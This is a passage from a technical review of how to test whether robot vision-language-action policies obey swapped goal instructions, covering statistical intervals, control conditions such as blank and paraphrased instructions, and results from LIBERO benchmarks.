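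Partial credit works best when the experimenter records it for every object, as with the predicates. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) uses a task in which a robot puts a named fruit on a plate. The grasp measure stays at zero unless the robot grasps the fruit named in the instruction. After a swap from one fruit to another, such as pear to peach, the robot reached for the original fruit in all 10 episodes. But a zero on the grasp measure could mean that the robot grasped the wrong fruit or that it failed to grasp the right one, so the measure alone gives only a lower bound on how often the policy follows the instruction.

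Coincidences can also inflate partial credit. In another experiment, Zhang, Li and colleagues kept the instruction and moved the requested object, and π0.5 closed its gripper on that object in 42 of 200 episodes. But in two of the five tasks, the object had been moved to a place where the robot had learned to pick up something else. When they excluded closures there, 29 episodes remained. Scoring by contact has a similar weakness, because an arm on its way to the ketchup may brush against the milk. The obedience effect corrects for this if it's applied to contacts too, by subtracting how often the robot touches the milk when the instruction names the ketchup from how often it does so when the instruction names the milk.

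### Intervals for a single rate

Swap results often lie close to 0% or 100%, where the usual interval of p̂ ± 1.96√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n) misbehaves. For 0 successes in 10 episodes it has no width at all, as if ten episodes had settled the matter. *The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026), which tests when vision-language models refuse requests, uses Wilson intervals for this reason. With k successes in n episodes, p̂ = k/n and z = 1.96, the 95% Wilson interval has the endpoints

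[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n).

*LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) lists the intervals for all ten-trial outcomes, and the interval for 0 out of 10 runs from 0% to 28%. All ten episodes in the fruit experiment went to the original fruit, so the result is compatible with a policy that follows the new instruction one time in four. Li and colleagues' result of 0 out of 250 on LIBERO-Goal is much stronger evidence because its upper limit is 1.5%.

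Estimating intermediate success rates takes even more episodes. *PhAIL* (2026), a benchmark on real robots, notes that an observed success rate of 70% has a confidence interval of about 40% to 89% with ten trials and 48% to 86% with twenty. Many robot experiments have no more than twenty trials.

### Comparing two commands from the same states

Measuring an obedience effect involves comparing runs under two commands, ideally from identical starting states. Some states are harder than others, and pairing the runs removes this source of variation. Li and colleagues store a short fingerprint of every starting state with its episode so they can verify the pairing afterwards.

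Let b be the number of starting states from which the robot achieves g′ only under the command g′, and c the number from which it achieves g′ only under the command g. With N pairs of runs, the obedience effect is (b − c)/N. Pairs in which both runs achieve g′, or neither does, contribute zero to the numerator.

McNemar's test asks whether b and c differ by more than chance would produce. If the command made no difference, each disagreeing pair would be equally likely to fall on either side, like a coin toss. The exact two-sided p-value is

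p = 2 · Σ C(b + c, i) · (1/2)^(b + c), summed from i = 0 to min(b, c).

*When One Step Is Enough* (2026) applies this to paired trials of robot policies when fewer than 25 pairs disagree, and uses an approximation when more do.

In the kitchen, the bowl goal had an effect of 10 points over the stove command, with 90 successes against 80. The table alone doesn't show how strong this evidence is. If b = 12 and c = 2, then p = 0.013. If b = 17 and c = 7, the effect is still 10 points, but p = 0.064 because the robot's behaviour varies more in both directions. *The Uncontrolled Variable* points out that publishing b and c lets readers repeat the test.

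A table with ten goals has 90 ordered pairs of commands, and a few will look significant by chance. Li and colleagues use the Holm correction, which requires stronger evidence for each comparison as the number of comparisons grows.

Repeated runs also aren't independent. *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* (2026) uses three pairs from each random seed. Because McNemar's test treats those pairs as separate evidence, the paper relies on a bootstrap that resamples whole seeds. Swaps have the same problem if one starting state is reused for nine new goals, or if all the episodes come from ten tasks. When Li and colleagues resampled tasks as well as episodes, the 95% interval for base OpenVLA's 38-point loss on reworded instructions widened from 31–45 points to 22–53.

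### The smallest effect that 500 episodes can detect

Two runs of the same policy with the same instruction can differ. OpenVLA-OFT has no random component, but the results of its low-precision arithmetic vary slightly with the load on the graphics card, and these small differences grow over an episode. Li and colleagues ran one OpenVLA-OFT configuration twice on the same 500 starting states, and 21 episodes (4.2%) had different outcomes.

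This rate of disagreement limits what a paired experiment can detect. If p_d is the share of pairs that disagree and Δ the true difference in success, a standard formula for the required number of pairs is

N ≈ [1.96√p_d + 0.84√(p_d − Δ²)]² / Δ²,

which gives an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level. With p_d = 0.042 and N = 500, the smallest detectable Δ is 2.6 points, the figure that Li and colleagues report.

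That figure is a best case for goal swaps. If the two commands lead to different outcomes in a quarter of the pairs, the formula gives about 6 points for the same 500 episodes. That is precise enough to find that OpenVLA-OFT obeys on LIBERO-Goal, where the effect is 100 points, but not to rank policies that hardly obey at all. In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, GR00T N1.7 and FastWAM completed the new goal in 0.5% and 0.0% of swapped episodes, a difference too small to show that GR00T is more obedient.

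These intervals also don't cover errors in the setup. Accidental repeats of Li and colleagues' reference runs differed by 0.8 points for OpenVLA-OFT and 2.0 for base OpenVLA, and two runs of base OpenVLA on LIBERO-Long differed by 5.0. Base OpenVLA first scored 30.0% on LIBERO-Spatial with the correct instruction, against a published 84.7%, because a modified software library had changed how the network processed its prompt. No error message appeared. A swap experiment on that broken copy would have shown many failures on the new goal, so it's worth reproducing the known success rate before changing any instructions.

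## Blank, meaningless and reworded goals as control conditions

To interpret a swap, it also helps to know what the policy does when its goal input is blank, meaningless or merely reworded. These controls isolate different things:

- A blank goal input reveals the default behaviour.
- Gibberish such as "xxx" fills the input without stating a goal, so it tests how the policy responds to text it can't use.
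- A paraphrase keeps the goal and changes the wording, so it tests whether the policy depends on the exact sentence from training.

A goal swap gives the policy a different valid goal, which blank, meaningless and reworded goals do not. The distinction matters because researchers have used all three as evidence that robots ignore or misunderstand their instructions.

### Blank instructions

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang et al., 2025) altered LIBERO tasks in seven ways, including the camera angle, the lighting and the wording of the instruction. Rewording the instruction did surprisingly little harm. It lowered OpenVLA-OFT's success rate from 97.1% to 81.5%, whereas changing the arm's starting pose lowered it to 37.2%. The policy might have understood varied language well, picked out keywords, or hardly used the instruction at all. Fei and colleagues doubted the keyword explanation because some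 of their rewrites replaced the keywords. To test whether the policy used the instruction, they ran all four suites with an empty instruction.

OpenVLA-OFT's success rate stayed about the same on LIBERO-Object. The paper reports a significant drop only on LIBERO-Long and concludes that the policy ends up "behaving more like a Vision-Action (VA) model", with its language component having no effect.

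The LIBERO-Object result is easy to believe because the layout identifies the task there, but the general claim that only LIBERO-Long shows a significant drop is much harder to accept. On LIBERO-Goal, a policy can score only about 10% without using its instruction, and Jang and colleagues cite earlier work in which OpenVLA-OFT, π0.5 and a third policy scored at most 12.0% there with an empty string. *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tests a modified π0 with a generic command such as "do something" in place of every instruction. The policy succeeded in 96.2% of episodes on LIBERO-Object, 79.0% on LIBERO-Spatial, 69.4% on LIBERO-Long and 5.4% on LIBERO-Goal.

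Even on LIBERO-Object, a high score with a blank instruction has two possible explanations. The policy may never use its instruction, or it may follow one when given and otherwise do whatever the scene suggests. Li and colleagues object to the blank-instruction test because it cannot distinguish between them, and prefer to give the policy a fluent instruction for another task.

In the hallway example, a blank goal can fail to distinguish the two agents. Suppose the goal reader goes by the floor colour whenever its goal input is blank. On a red floor, it then walks left, just like the floor reader. The two act differently there only when the goal is "right".

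Fei and colleagues also ran a real swap, changing instructions such as "pick up the alphabet soup" to "pick up the tomato sauce" and changing the success predicate to match. Success fell nearly to zero, and in the episodes they examined, the robots still tended to go for the original object. This is much better evidence for their claim than the blank instruction, at least in scenes where the layout reveals the task.

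### Gibberish

In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) replaced the instruction "Pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket" with strings such as "fdsgfdsgsd" and "xxx". The robot moved almost exactly as before and still went for the salad dressing. They concluded that the instruction contributes little to the policy's decisions.

This was a qualitative observation on one LIBERO-Object task, with no success rate. The robot may have been following a default behavior for unreadable input, as with a blank instruction. Nonsense is also not always harmless on this suite, since the random sentences that Jiang and colleagues tried lowered π0.5's success rate by about a third. That drop is ambiguous too, because strange text may disrupt a network without removing any information it was using.

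A better control for the effect of extra text is text of the same form with different content. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?*, collected failed episodes in another simulator and reran each from the same starting state. They added a written correction to the instruction in one condition, and in another a reversed correction that gave the wrong direction or the wrong part to grasp. Of 390 failures by three general-purpose VLAs, 12.8% became successes with the correction and 11.8% with the reversed correction, so the content evidently made little difference to success. A plain retry succeeded in 28.2% of cases, but it also used a new random seed, while the corrected runs kept the seed that had failed. These corrections concerned how to do the task rather than which task to do, but the same design would work for goals.

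### What robots do without a usable instruction

The paired LIBERO-Goal experiment by Jang and colleagues provides the most complete data on default behaviour, because they checked all ten success predicates after every step. They tested six policies, including NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7, a version of it that they fine-tuned, and two smaller VLAs, SmolVLA and Evo-1. Each figure below comes from 200 episodes.

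| Policy | Original task, original instruction | Original task, empty | Any task, empty | Any task, "do something" | Any task, "xxx" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 96.0% | 9.0% | 94.0% | 90.0% | 86.5% |
| GR00T N1.7 (fine-tuned) | 92.5% | 6.5% | 63.0% | 60.5% | 63.0% |
| Evo-1 | 92.0% | 5.0% | 56.5% | 68.0% | 64.5% |
| GR00T N1.7 (NVIDIA) | 96.0% | 3.0% | 43.5% | 51.5% | 49.5% |
| FastWAM | 95.5% | 2.5% | 30.5% | 37.5% | 34.0% |
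| SmolVLA | 75.5% | 0.0% | 2.5% | 0.0% | 1.0% |

Without an instruction, π0.5 still completes one of the kitchen's ten tasks in 94.0% of episodes, most often putting the bowl on the plate, though it would seem to fail if only the original task were counted. SmolVLA completes almost nothing, but even it touched the stove first in 198 of its 200 episodes with an empty instruction. None of the six policies ever stayed still, which Jang and colleagues defined as touching nothing, completing nothing and keeping the gripper within 5 cm of its starting position. They point out that the training demonstrations contain no example in which the right response is to do nothing.

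Each policy did the same task most often under all three inputs, but that task differed between policies. NVIDIA's GR00T usually put the bowl on top of the cabinet, while the fine-tuned version tended to do tasks involving the wine bottle or the stove. A default therefore depends on the policy as well as the scene. Changing the random seed also often changed the outcome from the same starting state, so a default is a distribution over tasks and can't be established from a single blank run.

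When Jang and colleagues gave two versions of GR00T the instruction for another task in the same scene, the models completed that task in 92.0% and 96.0% of episodes. With an empty instruction, they completed that other task from the same states in only 3.0% and 5.0%. These policies fit Li and colleagues' objection, because they follow an instruction when given one even though they fall back on habits without it. OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO-Object, however, carried on with the original task almost regardless of the instruction, so Fei and colleagues' reading is largely right in that case.

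Jang and colleagues fine-tuned GR00T again, this time replacing 15% of the instructions with blank, neutral or random text and training the policy to hold still on those samples. Across three training runs, the policy completed no tasks in 1,800 episodes where the instruction was empty, "do something" or "xxx". With proper instructions, its success rate was 91.5% to 95.0%, compared with 92.5% for the version without this training. Two policies can therefore respond to a blank goal in opposite ways but follow real goals about equally well.

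Impossible instructions are another useful control. The two original GR00T policies completed some ordinary task in 61.0% and 73.0% of episodes when told to "eat the cream cheese" or "paint the cabinet red". The retrained versions, which had learned to stay still when given meaningless input, completed a task in 66% to 70% of episodes when the instruction named an absent object. An experimenter who accidentally chooses an invalid new goal will therefore often see purposeful behaviour, and could easily report it as disobedience.

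The first actions under "xxx" differ little from those under a blank instruction. For the fine-tuned GR00T, the median distance from the actions under an empty string was 0.175 for "xxx" and 2.670 for a proper instruction. Random noise alone produced a distance above 1.179 only 5% of the time. For π0.5, however, 22.0% of proper instructions also fell within the noise range. These cases were concentrated in three tasks, including the one it performs by default. A small change from the blank condition isn't a sign of disobedience when the instruction names the default task.

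### Rewording the same goal

In *LIBERO-Para*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of wording on LIBERO-Goal. They wrote 4,092 paraphrases of the ten instructions, varying the action and the name of the object separately, and used none of them in training. The success rates of the seven policy configurations fell by between 22.8 and 51.9 percentage points. OpenVLA-OFT fell from 97.9% to 64.7%, π0.5 from 97.6% to 71.4%, and the much smaller VLA-Adapter from 98.2% to 46.3%.

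Rewording the object's name caused most of the loss in success. Success was 19.8 to 51.0 points lower when a paraphrase replaced the name than when it kept it, even if the replacement was a common synonym such as "range" for "stove". Indirect requests also lowered average success, from 82.7% with the original action wording to about 48% when the instruction was a question or a hint. The overall losses also depend on the mix of paraphrases. According to *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), 2,963 of the 4,092 paraphrases change both the action and the object.

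Newer policies still succeed less often when the goal is reworded. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) reports success rates from 51.16% to 82.24% on the same paraphrases. *CoBoVLA* (2026) reports a policy that loses only 10.3 points, but its developers ran each paraphrase once and compared the result with averages of five runs.

The cause of these failures is less certain. Kim, Kim and colleagues compared the gripper's path in each failed episode with the average path of successful ones. In 79.5% to 95.5% of failures, the path was further from that average than any successful path had been, and they infer that the policy had misidentified the task. But a robot that wandered about, or approached the right object from an odd angle, would also be far from the usual path. Checking the other nine success predicates would help to distinguish these cases. *Meaning Reaches Object Choice but Not Completion*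 (2026) cites earlier work in which robots still chose the intended object after a rewording but succeeded less often, which suggests that rewording can impair how a robot carries out a goal even when it identifies the goal correctly.

Li and colleagues used a language model to write paraphrases that kept every reference to an object. Using one paraphrase per episode lowered base OpenVLA's success rate on LIBERO-Spatial from 85.6% to 47.6%. Substituting words lowered success by 14.8 points, typos and odd capitals by 28.8, and restructuring the sentence by 48.0. OpenVLA-OFT lost 10.4 points on LIBERO-Goal, far less than the 33.2 in *LIBERO-Para*, probably because these paraphrases kept the object names.

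Paraphrases can also accidentally change the task. One of the researchers judged that 32% of the evaluated paraphrases did so, although they had passed a check by a second language model. The estimated losses stayed within their original confidence intervals when the analysis included only the remaining paraphrases.

A policy that performs equally well on paraphrased instructions may understand them, or it may not be using the instruction at all. The floor reader in the hallway, for example, is perfectly robust to rewording. OpenVLA-OFT's success on LIBERO-Object likewise depends so little on the instruction that rewording can lower it by almost nothing. Li and colleagues found that paraphrasing clearly reduced success for OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 only on LIBERO-Goal, where every success depends on the instruction. This largely explains why LIBERO-Plus, which covers all four suites, found language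 changes fairly harmless and LIBERO-Para did not.

### Training on paraphrases

Training the policy on varied wording removes most of the drop in success that rewording causes. Li and colleagues trained base OpenVLA for another 2,000 steps on its own LIBERO-Spatial demonstrations, replacing the instructions with 210 paraphrases. A control version had the same extra training with the original instructions. They also tested phrasings that neither version had seen, with polite openings and filler words. The last column gives success on the original task when the instruction named a different one.

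| Version of base OpenVLA | Training wording | Paraphrase | Withheld phrasing | Wrong instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before extra training | 85.6% | 47.6% | 57.6% | 2.4% |
| Trained on paraphrases | 81.6% | 83.6% | 83.6% | 2.8% |
| Control | 82.8% | 50.8% | 56.4% | not reported |

The control still lost 32.0 points when the instruction was paraphrased, so the improvement came from the varied wording rather than the additional training. The wrong-instruction column shows that the policy had not become robust by ignoring its instruction, since 97% of its success still depended on the correct one. The same method reduced the loss from paraphrasing on LIBERO-Goal from 36.8 to 4.0 points, and success under a wrong instruction remained at zero. Language models wrote all of these phrasings, including the withheld ones, so the benefit may be smaller for requests from people.

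### A new goal in new words

Suppose an experimenter replaces "put the wine bottle on the rack" with "could you get the cooker going?". The robot now has a different goal, phrased in an unfamiliar way. If it fails, the experimenter can't tell which change caused the failure, and for a policy like base OpenVLA, the wording alone could lower the score by tens of points.

When the policy has trained on the new goal, the test can use the exact training sentence, as Jang and colleagues did. *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* describes a design that changes one thing at a time by pairing the same starting state with the original instruction, a paraphrase of it, and the training instruction for another task.

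The training data contains no sentence for an unfamiliar goal, so the experimenter needs a comparison with the original goal in similarly unfamiliar words. Suppose a policy achieves the original goal in 90% of episodes with the usual wording and 50% with a paraphrase, and achieves a new goal in 45%. Most of the drop from 90% to 45% could be due to the wording, though without the paraphrase result the policy would seem to disregard the new goal about half the time. This is only a rough correction, since Li and colleagues found that the effect of a paraphrase on the success rate varies sharply between tasks.

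In the first three rows of the table, success means completing the original task. In the last, it means completing the new one.

| Control | What it changes | What a failure can mean | What a success can mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank goal | removes the goal | the policy needs the goal, or empty input disrupts it | the policy ignores the goal, or its default is the original task |
| Gibberish | replaces the goal with unusable text | the policy needs the goal, or strange text disrupts it | the same as for a blank goal |
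| Paraphrase | the wording only | the policy misread the goal or acted on it badly, or the paraphrase changed the task | the policy copes with the wording, or ignores it |
| New goal in unfamiliar wording | the goal and the wording | the policy disregards the goal, can't interpret the sentence, or can't do the task | the policy obeys, or the new goal was its default |

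## Swaps among goals the policy has been trained on

If the experimenter words the swapped-in goal exactly as in training, unfamiliar wording can't explain a failure. But the robot may still be unable to carry out that goal in this scene, and how likely that is depends on what it practised there.

Researchers often call a goal "in distribution" if it occurred in training. For a goal swap this is too loose, because the description has to apply to the pair of scene and goal. The hallway agent has trained on the red floor and on the word "right", but never on the two together. Pairs fall into three grades of familiarity:

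- In a trained pairing, the scene and the goal occurred together in training.
- In a new pairing, the agent has trained on the goal, but only in other scenes.
- An unfamiliar goal is one that the agent never trained to achieve in any scene.

On the red floor, "right" is a new pairing, and "stop halfway" would be an unfamiliar goal. No swap in the hallway produces a trained pairing, because each floor colour had only one goal during training. Such a swap would require a third colour, say green, on which the agent had trained with both words.

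### Which pairs occurred in training

It seems reasonable to count LIBERO-Goal swaps as trained pairings of scene and goal, because all ten tasks use the same kitchen, the same objects and the same regions for placing them, as Jang and colleagues describe. A swap takes a starting state from one task's file and the instruction from another's, and the files place the objects slightly differently. How finely to divide scenes is therefore a judgement. On the strictest reading every pairing is new, since no two starting states are quite identical.

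The LIBERO suites differ a lot in the swaps they allow. The scene counts below come from *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, and the swap counts for the first three suites come from Xie and Alanwar.

| Suite | Scenes and tasks | Swaps between the suite's own tasks |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Goal | one scene, ten tasks | 90, all to trained pairings |
| LIBERO-Object | ten scenes, one task each | 50, all to new pairings |
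| LIBERO-Spatial | ten placements, one shared success predicate | none that the existing predicate can score |
| LIBERO-Long | nine scenes, eight of them with one task | two to trained pairings, in the scene with two tasks |

Relabelling makes the training pairs harder to list. Suppose the agent starts on a red floor with the goal "left" but ends up in the right-hand room. Relabelling stores a second copy of the episode with the goal "right", so the network learns from the pair of red floor and "right" even though nobody gave that command there. Conversely, an algorithm that learns only from relabelled episodes never updates on a commanded goal that the agent failed to reach, however often the command was given. The grade therefore depends on the pairs used in the updates, which may differ from those in a log of commands.

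It also matters whether those pairs included any successes. Andrychowicz and colleagues' method keeps failed attempts too, so a pair can be used in thousands of updates even if the agent never achieved the goal.

### What a trained pairing can establish

Failure on a trained pairing is strong evidence against obedience, because the robot has already learned to carry out that instruction in that scene. Suppose a robot succeeds in 95% of its attempts to open a drawer. If it tried every time it was told to, the probability of ten failures in a row would be 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion, so clumsiness can't plausibly explain such a result.

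OpenVLA-OFT's failure on the two-armed robot was probably of this kind. The task suggests that the demonstrations covered all three ingredients. If they did, a lack of training on some ingredients doesn't explain why the robot so often approached the wrong one.

The argument holds only if the policy is competent, though, and training on a pair doesn't guarantee that. Base OpenVLA, for example, failed nearly half of its LIBERO-Long runs even with the correct instruction. A policy can also lose competence when test conditions differ from training. When Xie and Alanwar blurred both camera images and added noise, OpenVLA-OFT's success on swapped LIBERO-Goal episodes fell from 97% to 11%. Success fell by the same proportion for every wording of the instruction, as one would expect if the robot couldn't see well enough to do the tasks.

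Success also shows that the policy obeys its goal input, but only for the pairs of goals tested. A policy might store one movement per training sentence and use the sentence to pick among them. It would then obey every swap among those sentences in the kitchen where it was trained, but might fail with any other sentence or in any other kitchen.

### The same swap in two suites

Xie and Alanwar ran the same goal swap on LIBERO-Goal, where only the instruction identifies the task, and on LIBERO-Object, where the layout also identifies it. They ran 21,350 episodes with OpenVLA-OFT, at about six seconds each, and then another 5,400 with π0.5 under the same protocol. Both totals include control runs with the matching instruction.

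In a swapped episode, the robot began from a fixed starting state of one task but received the instruction for another task that it could achieve in the same scene. The program checked every task's success predicate and ended the episode when any task was complete or the robot reached the suite's usual step limit. It then recorded the completed task, if there was one.

Each LIBERO-Goal task has nine possible replacements. With ten tasks and five starting states per task, that makes 450 swapped episodes for every wording. The wordings ran from the original training sentence to an empty string:

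| Form of the new instruction | OpenVLA-OFT completed the new goal | π0.5 completed the new goal |
|---|---|---|
| Original sentence | 97% | 97% |
| Paraphrase | 97% | 96% |
| Content words only | 74% | 82% |
| 30% of words deleted | 67% | 77% |
| Random letters or empty string | 10–13% | 7–12% |

With the original sentence, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well after a swap as in its ordinary evaluation, where it scores 97.9%. Starting from another task's file evidently lowered its score very little, which supports treating these as trained pairings. Jang and colleagues' two versions of GR00T obeyed their goal input about as well on this suite.

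The middle rows need more careful interpretation. Deleting the last word of "put the bowl on the stove" leaves a fragment that also fits putting the bowl on the plate, so the policy can fail the task without disobeying the instruction. The paraphrases were presumably mild. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell by a third on the much more varied rewordings in *LIBERO-Para*.

### Ten per cent from a single default task

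Xie and Alanwar found that when OpenVLA-OFT receives random letters instead of an instruction, it carries out one default task, either turning on the stove or putting the bowl on the stove. It still completes the "instructed" task in 10 to 13% of episodes, but only because the replaced instruction happened to name the default task, so these successes are not evidence that it follows a trace of the instruction.

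The design determines the size of the effect. Of the 90 swaps, nine have turning on the stove as the new goal, one from each of the other tasks' starting states. A robot that always turns on the stove completes those nine and fails the other 81, so it scores 10%.

A robot that chooses its task from the starting state alone can match at most one of the nine instructions tried from that state, so it can score at most 11%. A score of 13% is about eight episodes above this limit. Differences between the random strings may sometimes make the robot choose a different task, but eight episodes are too few to support a firm conclusion.

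The obedience effect compares two valid commands. A robot given a readable instruction for another task carries out that task and seldom performs its default, so the effect on LIBERO-Goal is close to the full 97 points, with no need to subtract this 10% as a baseline.

### How far the obedience extends

The two policies differ greatly despite their identical 97% scores. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang and colleagues gave the correct LIBERO-Goal instruction but moved the object it named. They put the bowl, cream cheese and wine bottle in six new positions each and left the usual places empty. In the table, "reached" means the gripper first closed on the right object. One completion rate is higher than the reaching rate because a robot can miss at first and still complete the task.

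| Distance from the usual place | Episodes | OpenVLA-OFT reached | OpenVLA-OFT completed | π0.5 reached | π0.5 completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 cm | 40 | 5.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 47.5% |
| 20–30 cm | 40 | 2.5% | 0.0% | 55.0% | 57.5% |
| Over 30 cm | 100 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 24.0% | 6.0% |

OpenVLA-OFT reached the object in only two of the 40 episodes where the object had moved less than 20 cm. So the instruction selects the right movement, but that movement goes to where the object used to be. π0.5 adapts well to small displacements but much less well to large ones.

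For a supervisor, this difference matters more than any gap between two scores near 97%. A supervisor who redirects OpenVLA-OFT among its ten kitchen tasks can expect it to follow the new goal as long as the objects stay roughly where they were in the demonstrations. The swap test on trained pairings can't detect this limit because it keeps the objects in those positions.

### New pairings in LIBERO-Object

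The LIBERO-Object scene for the ketchup task also contains barbecue sauce, salad dressing, alphabet soup, cream cheese and milk, each of which is the target in another scene. The policy has trained on "pick up the milk and place it in the basket", but never in the ketchup scene. Every scene has five such alternatives, and every swap is a new pairing of instruction and scene.

OpenVLA-OFT behaved as if it had no instruction. Xie and Alanwar report that in swapped episodes it completed the scene's original task 97 to 100% of the time and the new task 0 to 1% of the time, regardless of how the new instruction was worded. It also completed the original task in 97 to 100% of episodes when the instruction was random letters or an empty string.

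These figures come from a checkpoint trained only on LIBERO-Object, where the policy never needed the instruction, but this narrow training doesn't seem to explain the result. A single OpenVLA-OFT policy trained on all four suites completed the new goal in 98% of swaps on LIBERO-Goal and 0% on LIBERO-Object, so the same policy can follow the instruction in one scene and ignore it in another. Li and colleagues found the same contrast between the suites using a different score. However, a cue that identifies the task doesn't always make the policy ignore the instruction. Xie and Alanwar saw no such effect from a coloured tag in the training images.

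π0.5 behaved differently. It completed the new goal in 28% of the swapped episodes, the original goal in 30% and neither in 42%, with about the same split in every scene. Without readable instructions, its ordinary success on LIBERO-Object fell to between 62% and 72%. Evidently π0.5 uses the instruction even where the layout makes it redundant, but this doesn't amount to reliable obedience. With 250 swapped episodes per wording, the gap between 28% and 30% could easily be chance.

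### Why the LIBERO-Object verdict is weaker

If the policy was trained on the new goal in the same scene, we know that the robot can do the task there. We don't know this for swaps on LIBERO-Object, although the skill looks almost the same throughout the suite. Every task is to pick up an object and put it in the basket, and the robot has handled all ten objects. But it hasn't practised, for example, picking up the milk from its position in the ketchup scene. As the arm moves towards the milk, the cameras also produce images unlike any in the demonstrations.

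In another test, Zhang and colleagues kept the correct LIBERO-Object instruction but swapped the positions of the requested object and another one. OpenVLA-OFT closed its gripper where the requested object used to be in all 100 episodes. So there's no sign that it can fetch a familiar object from a new position, even when the instruction matches the usual task. Its failure to fetch the milk after a goal swap is therefore poor evidence of what it would do if it had that ability.

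The swap still supports the narrower conclusion that the instruction has practically no control over the outcome in these scenes. When the instruction named the milk, OpenVLA-OFT completed the ketchup task nearly every time, rather than reaching for the milk and missing. It did the same when the instruction was random letters. The swap doesn't show whether the policy would also be unaffected by an instruction for a second task it had been trained on in the same scene. The results on LIBERO-Goal give some reason to doubt that it would.

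For π0.5 the ambiguity is worse, because 42% of its episodes ended with neither goal complete. Zhang and colleagues' gripper records suggest what may have happened in many of them. They chose five pairs of scene and request in which the first three places below were distinct. In 200 episodes, π0.5 first closed its gripper as follows:

- the requested object's old training place, 157 times;
- the place of the scene's original target, 36 times;
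- the requested object itself, twice;
- elsewhere, 5 times.

The demonstrations put every target at one of only two positions, so in many other pairs some of the three places must coincide. If π0.5 sends the robot to the milk's old place and the ketchup is now there, the robot completes the original task and appears to disregard the instruction, whereas if the milk is there, the robot appears to obey.

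Part of Xie and Alanwar's split between new, original and neither could come from these coincidences. If so, even the 28% overstates how well π0.5 finds the object it's told to fetch. This is only a conjecture, because they recorded completed tasks and not gripper positions. They could test it by sorting their 50 combinations of scene and instruction by what is at the recalled place.

The result also depends on which version of π0.5 is tested. When Jiang and colleagues tried the same 50 combinations, their π0.5 completed the new goal less than half as often as Xie and Alanwar's, and the original goal more than twice as often. Xie and Alanwar used a public version fine-tuned with LeRobot, an open-source robot-learning library, whereas Jiang and colleagues worked from the code that π0.5's developer released. The difference probably comes from the fine-tuning, the software that runs the policy,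 or details of the scoring. It can't come from the choice of instructions, because both tests used the same combinations.

The effect also occurs when every scene contains the same objects. In Jiang and colleagues' real-robot experiment, all six scenes had the same six objects in different arrangements. π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 still went for the original target in most trials, so the arrangement alone was apparently enough to trigger the old task.

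### Another fruit, and the same fruit in another place

*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* combines a goal swap with a test of whether the robot can find a moved target. The policy is π0.5, fine-tuned on 500 demonstrations for each of ten tasks in VLABench, a simulated benchmark. Both tests use the Select Fruit task, in which the robot must put a named fruit on a plate.

In the prompt swap, the instruction named another fruit in view, such as the peach instead of the pear, but the arm went to the original fruit in all 10 episodes. Objects and prompts vary across the demonstrations, so the peach was probably the target in some of them, but not in this arrangement. The swap would then be a new pairing, like those in LIBERO-Object.

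The paper interprets the result as a failure to use language rather than an inability to act, because the robot stayed competent and purposeful throughout. But reaching smoothly for the pear only shows competence at the old task, not that the robot could have picked up the peach from where it lay.

In the position swap, the instruction stayed the same, but the named fruit changed places with another object, chosen at random, before the robot moved. The robot grasped the relocated fruit in only 3 of 18 episodes (17%) and reached for the original location in the other 15. The 95% Wilson interval is 6% to 39%, so the true rate is quite uncertain but clearly far below what one would want from a robot that can see the fruit.

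Together, the two tests suggest that the arm's movement depends more on the pear's original location than on the pear itself. The prompt swap result alone could also mean that the robot had learned to look for the pear in this scene, whatever the instruction. In that case it would have followed the pear to its new place, but it mostly returned to the old spot, where something else now lay. The paper similarly concludes that the policy relies on a memorized layout.

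The position swap also weakens the evidence that the policy's problem is specifically with language. The robot usually went to the wrong fruit even when given the instruction that belonged to the scene. If it can seldom fetch a fruit from an unfamiliar position, it might have failed to put the peach on the plate even if it had processed the word "peach" correctly.

Although the arm went to the original fruit every time, there is some evidence that the new word reached the network. The experimenters trained a linear probe on activations from the middle of π0.5's language model to estimate how much of the task remained. Its training data included swapped instructions, which they labelled as no progress. On images from a demonstration, the probe's estimate fell normally with the original instruction but stayed near "no progress" when the instruction named another object. So these activations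 contain enough information to distinguish a matching instruction from a swapped one, at least for a probe trained to do so.

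## Swaps to goals the policy has not been trained on

The peach and the milk were familiar objects that the robot had probably learned to fetch in some other arrangement. *When Vision Overrides Language* points out that nobody can foresee every task a user will want, so a supervisor will eventually ask for something that no demonstration covers. Developers pre-train robot policies on large datasets partly so that a policy tuned on a few tasks can handle others. If the goal input works only for goals from the training set, the supervisor can choose among those goals but can't set a new one.

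An unfamiliar goal also tests whether the policy merely uses its goal input to pick from stored routines, as OpenVLA-OFT seems to do in the LIBERO-Goal kitchen. The policy has no routine made for a goal outside its training set, so if it achieves such a goal, and wouldn't have done so anyway, it must have used the content of the goal. Failure is much less informative, because the robot may never have learned the movements required for the new goal.

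### LIBERO-CF

LIBERO-CF, the benchmark in *When Vision Overrides Language*, keeps the LIBERO layouts but gives the robot a different, feasible instruction. It has 50 tasks in four suites, and each policy attempts every task 50 times. A "faithful" score counts contact with the object named in the instruction (the grounding rate) or completion of the new task, and a "biased" score counts the same two outcomes for the scene's original task.

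The suites differ in how unfamiliar their goals are:

- CF-Object asks for a different object from the one that belongs to the scene. This is much the same swap as in LIBERO-Object, so these goals are probably new pairings.
- CF-Spatial asks for objects that were only part of the background in the original tasks. The robot has seen them many times, but most of these goals are unfamiliar.
- CF-Long sets tasks of several steps with new targets. The whole task is new, though the robot may have practised some of its parts.
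- CF-OOD asks for objects that never appeared in fine-tuning, which makes its goals the most unfamiliar of all.

"Unfamiliar" here means not seen during fine-tuning on LIBERO. These policies had already trained on a lot of other robot data, and a tester can rarely check whether it included similar goals.

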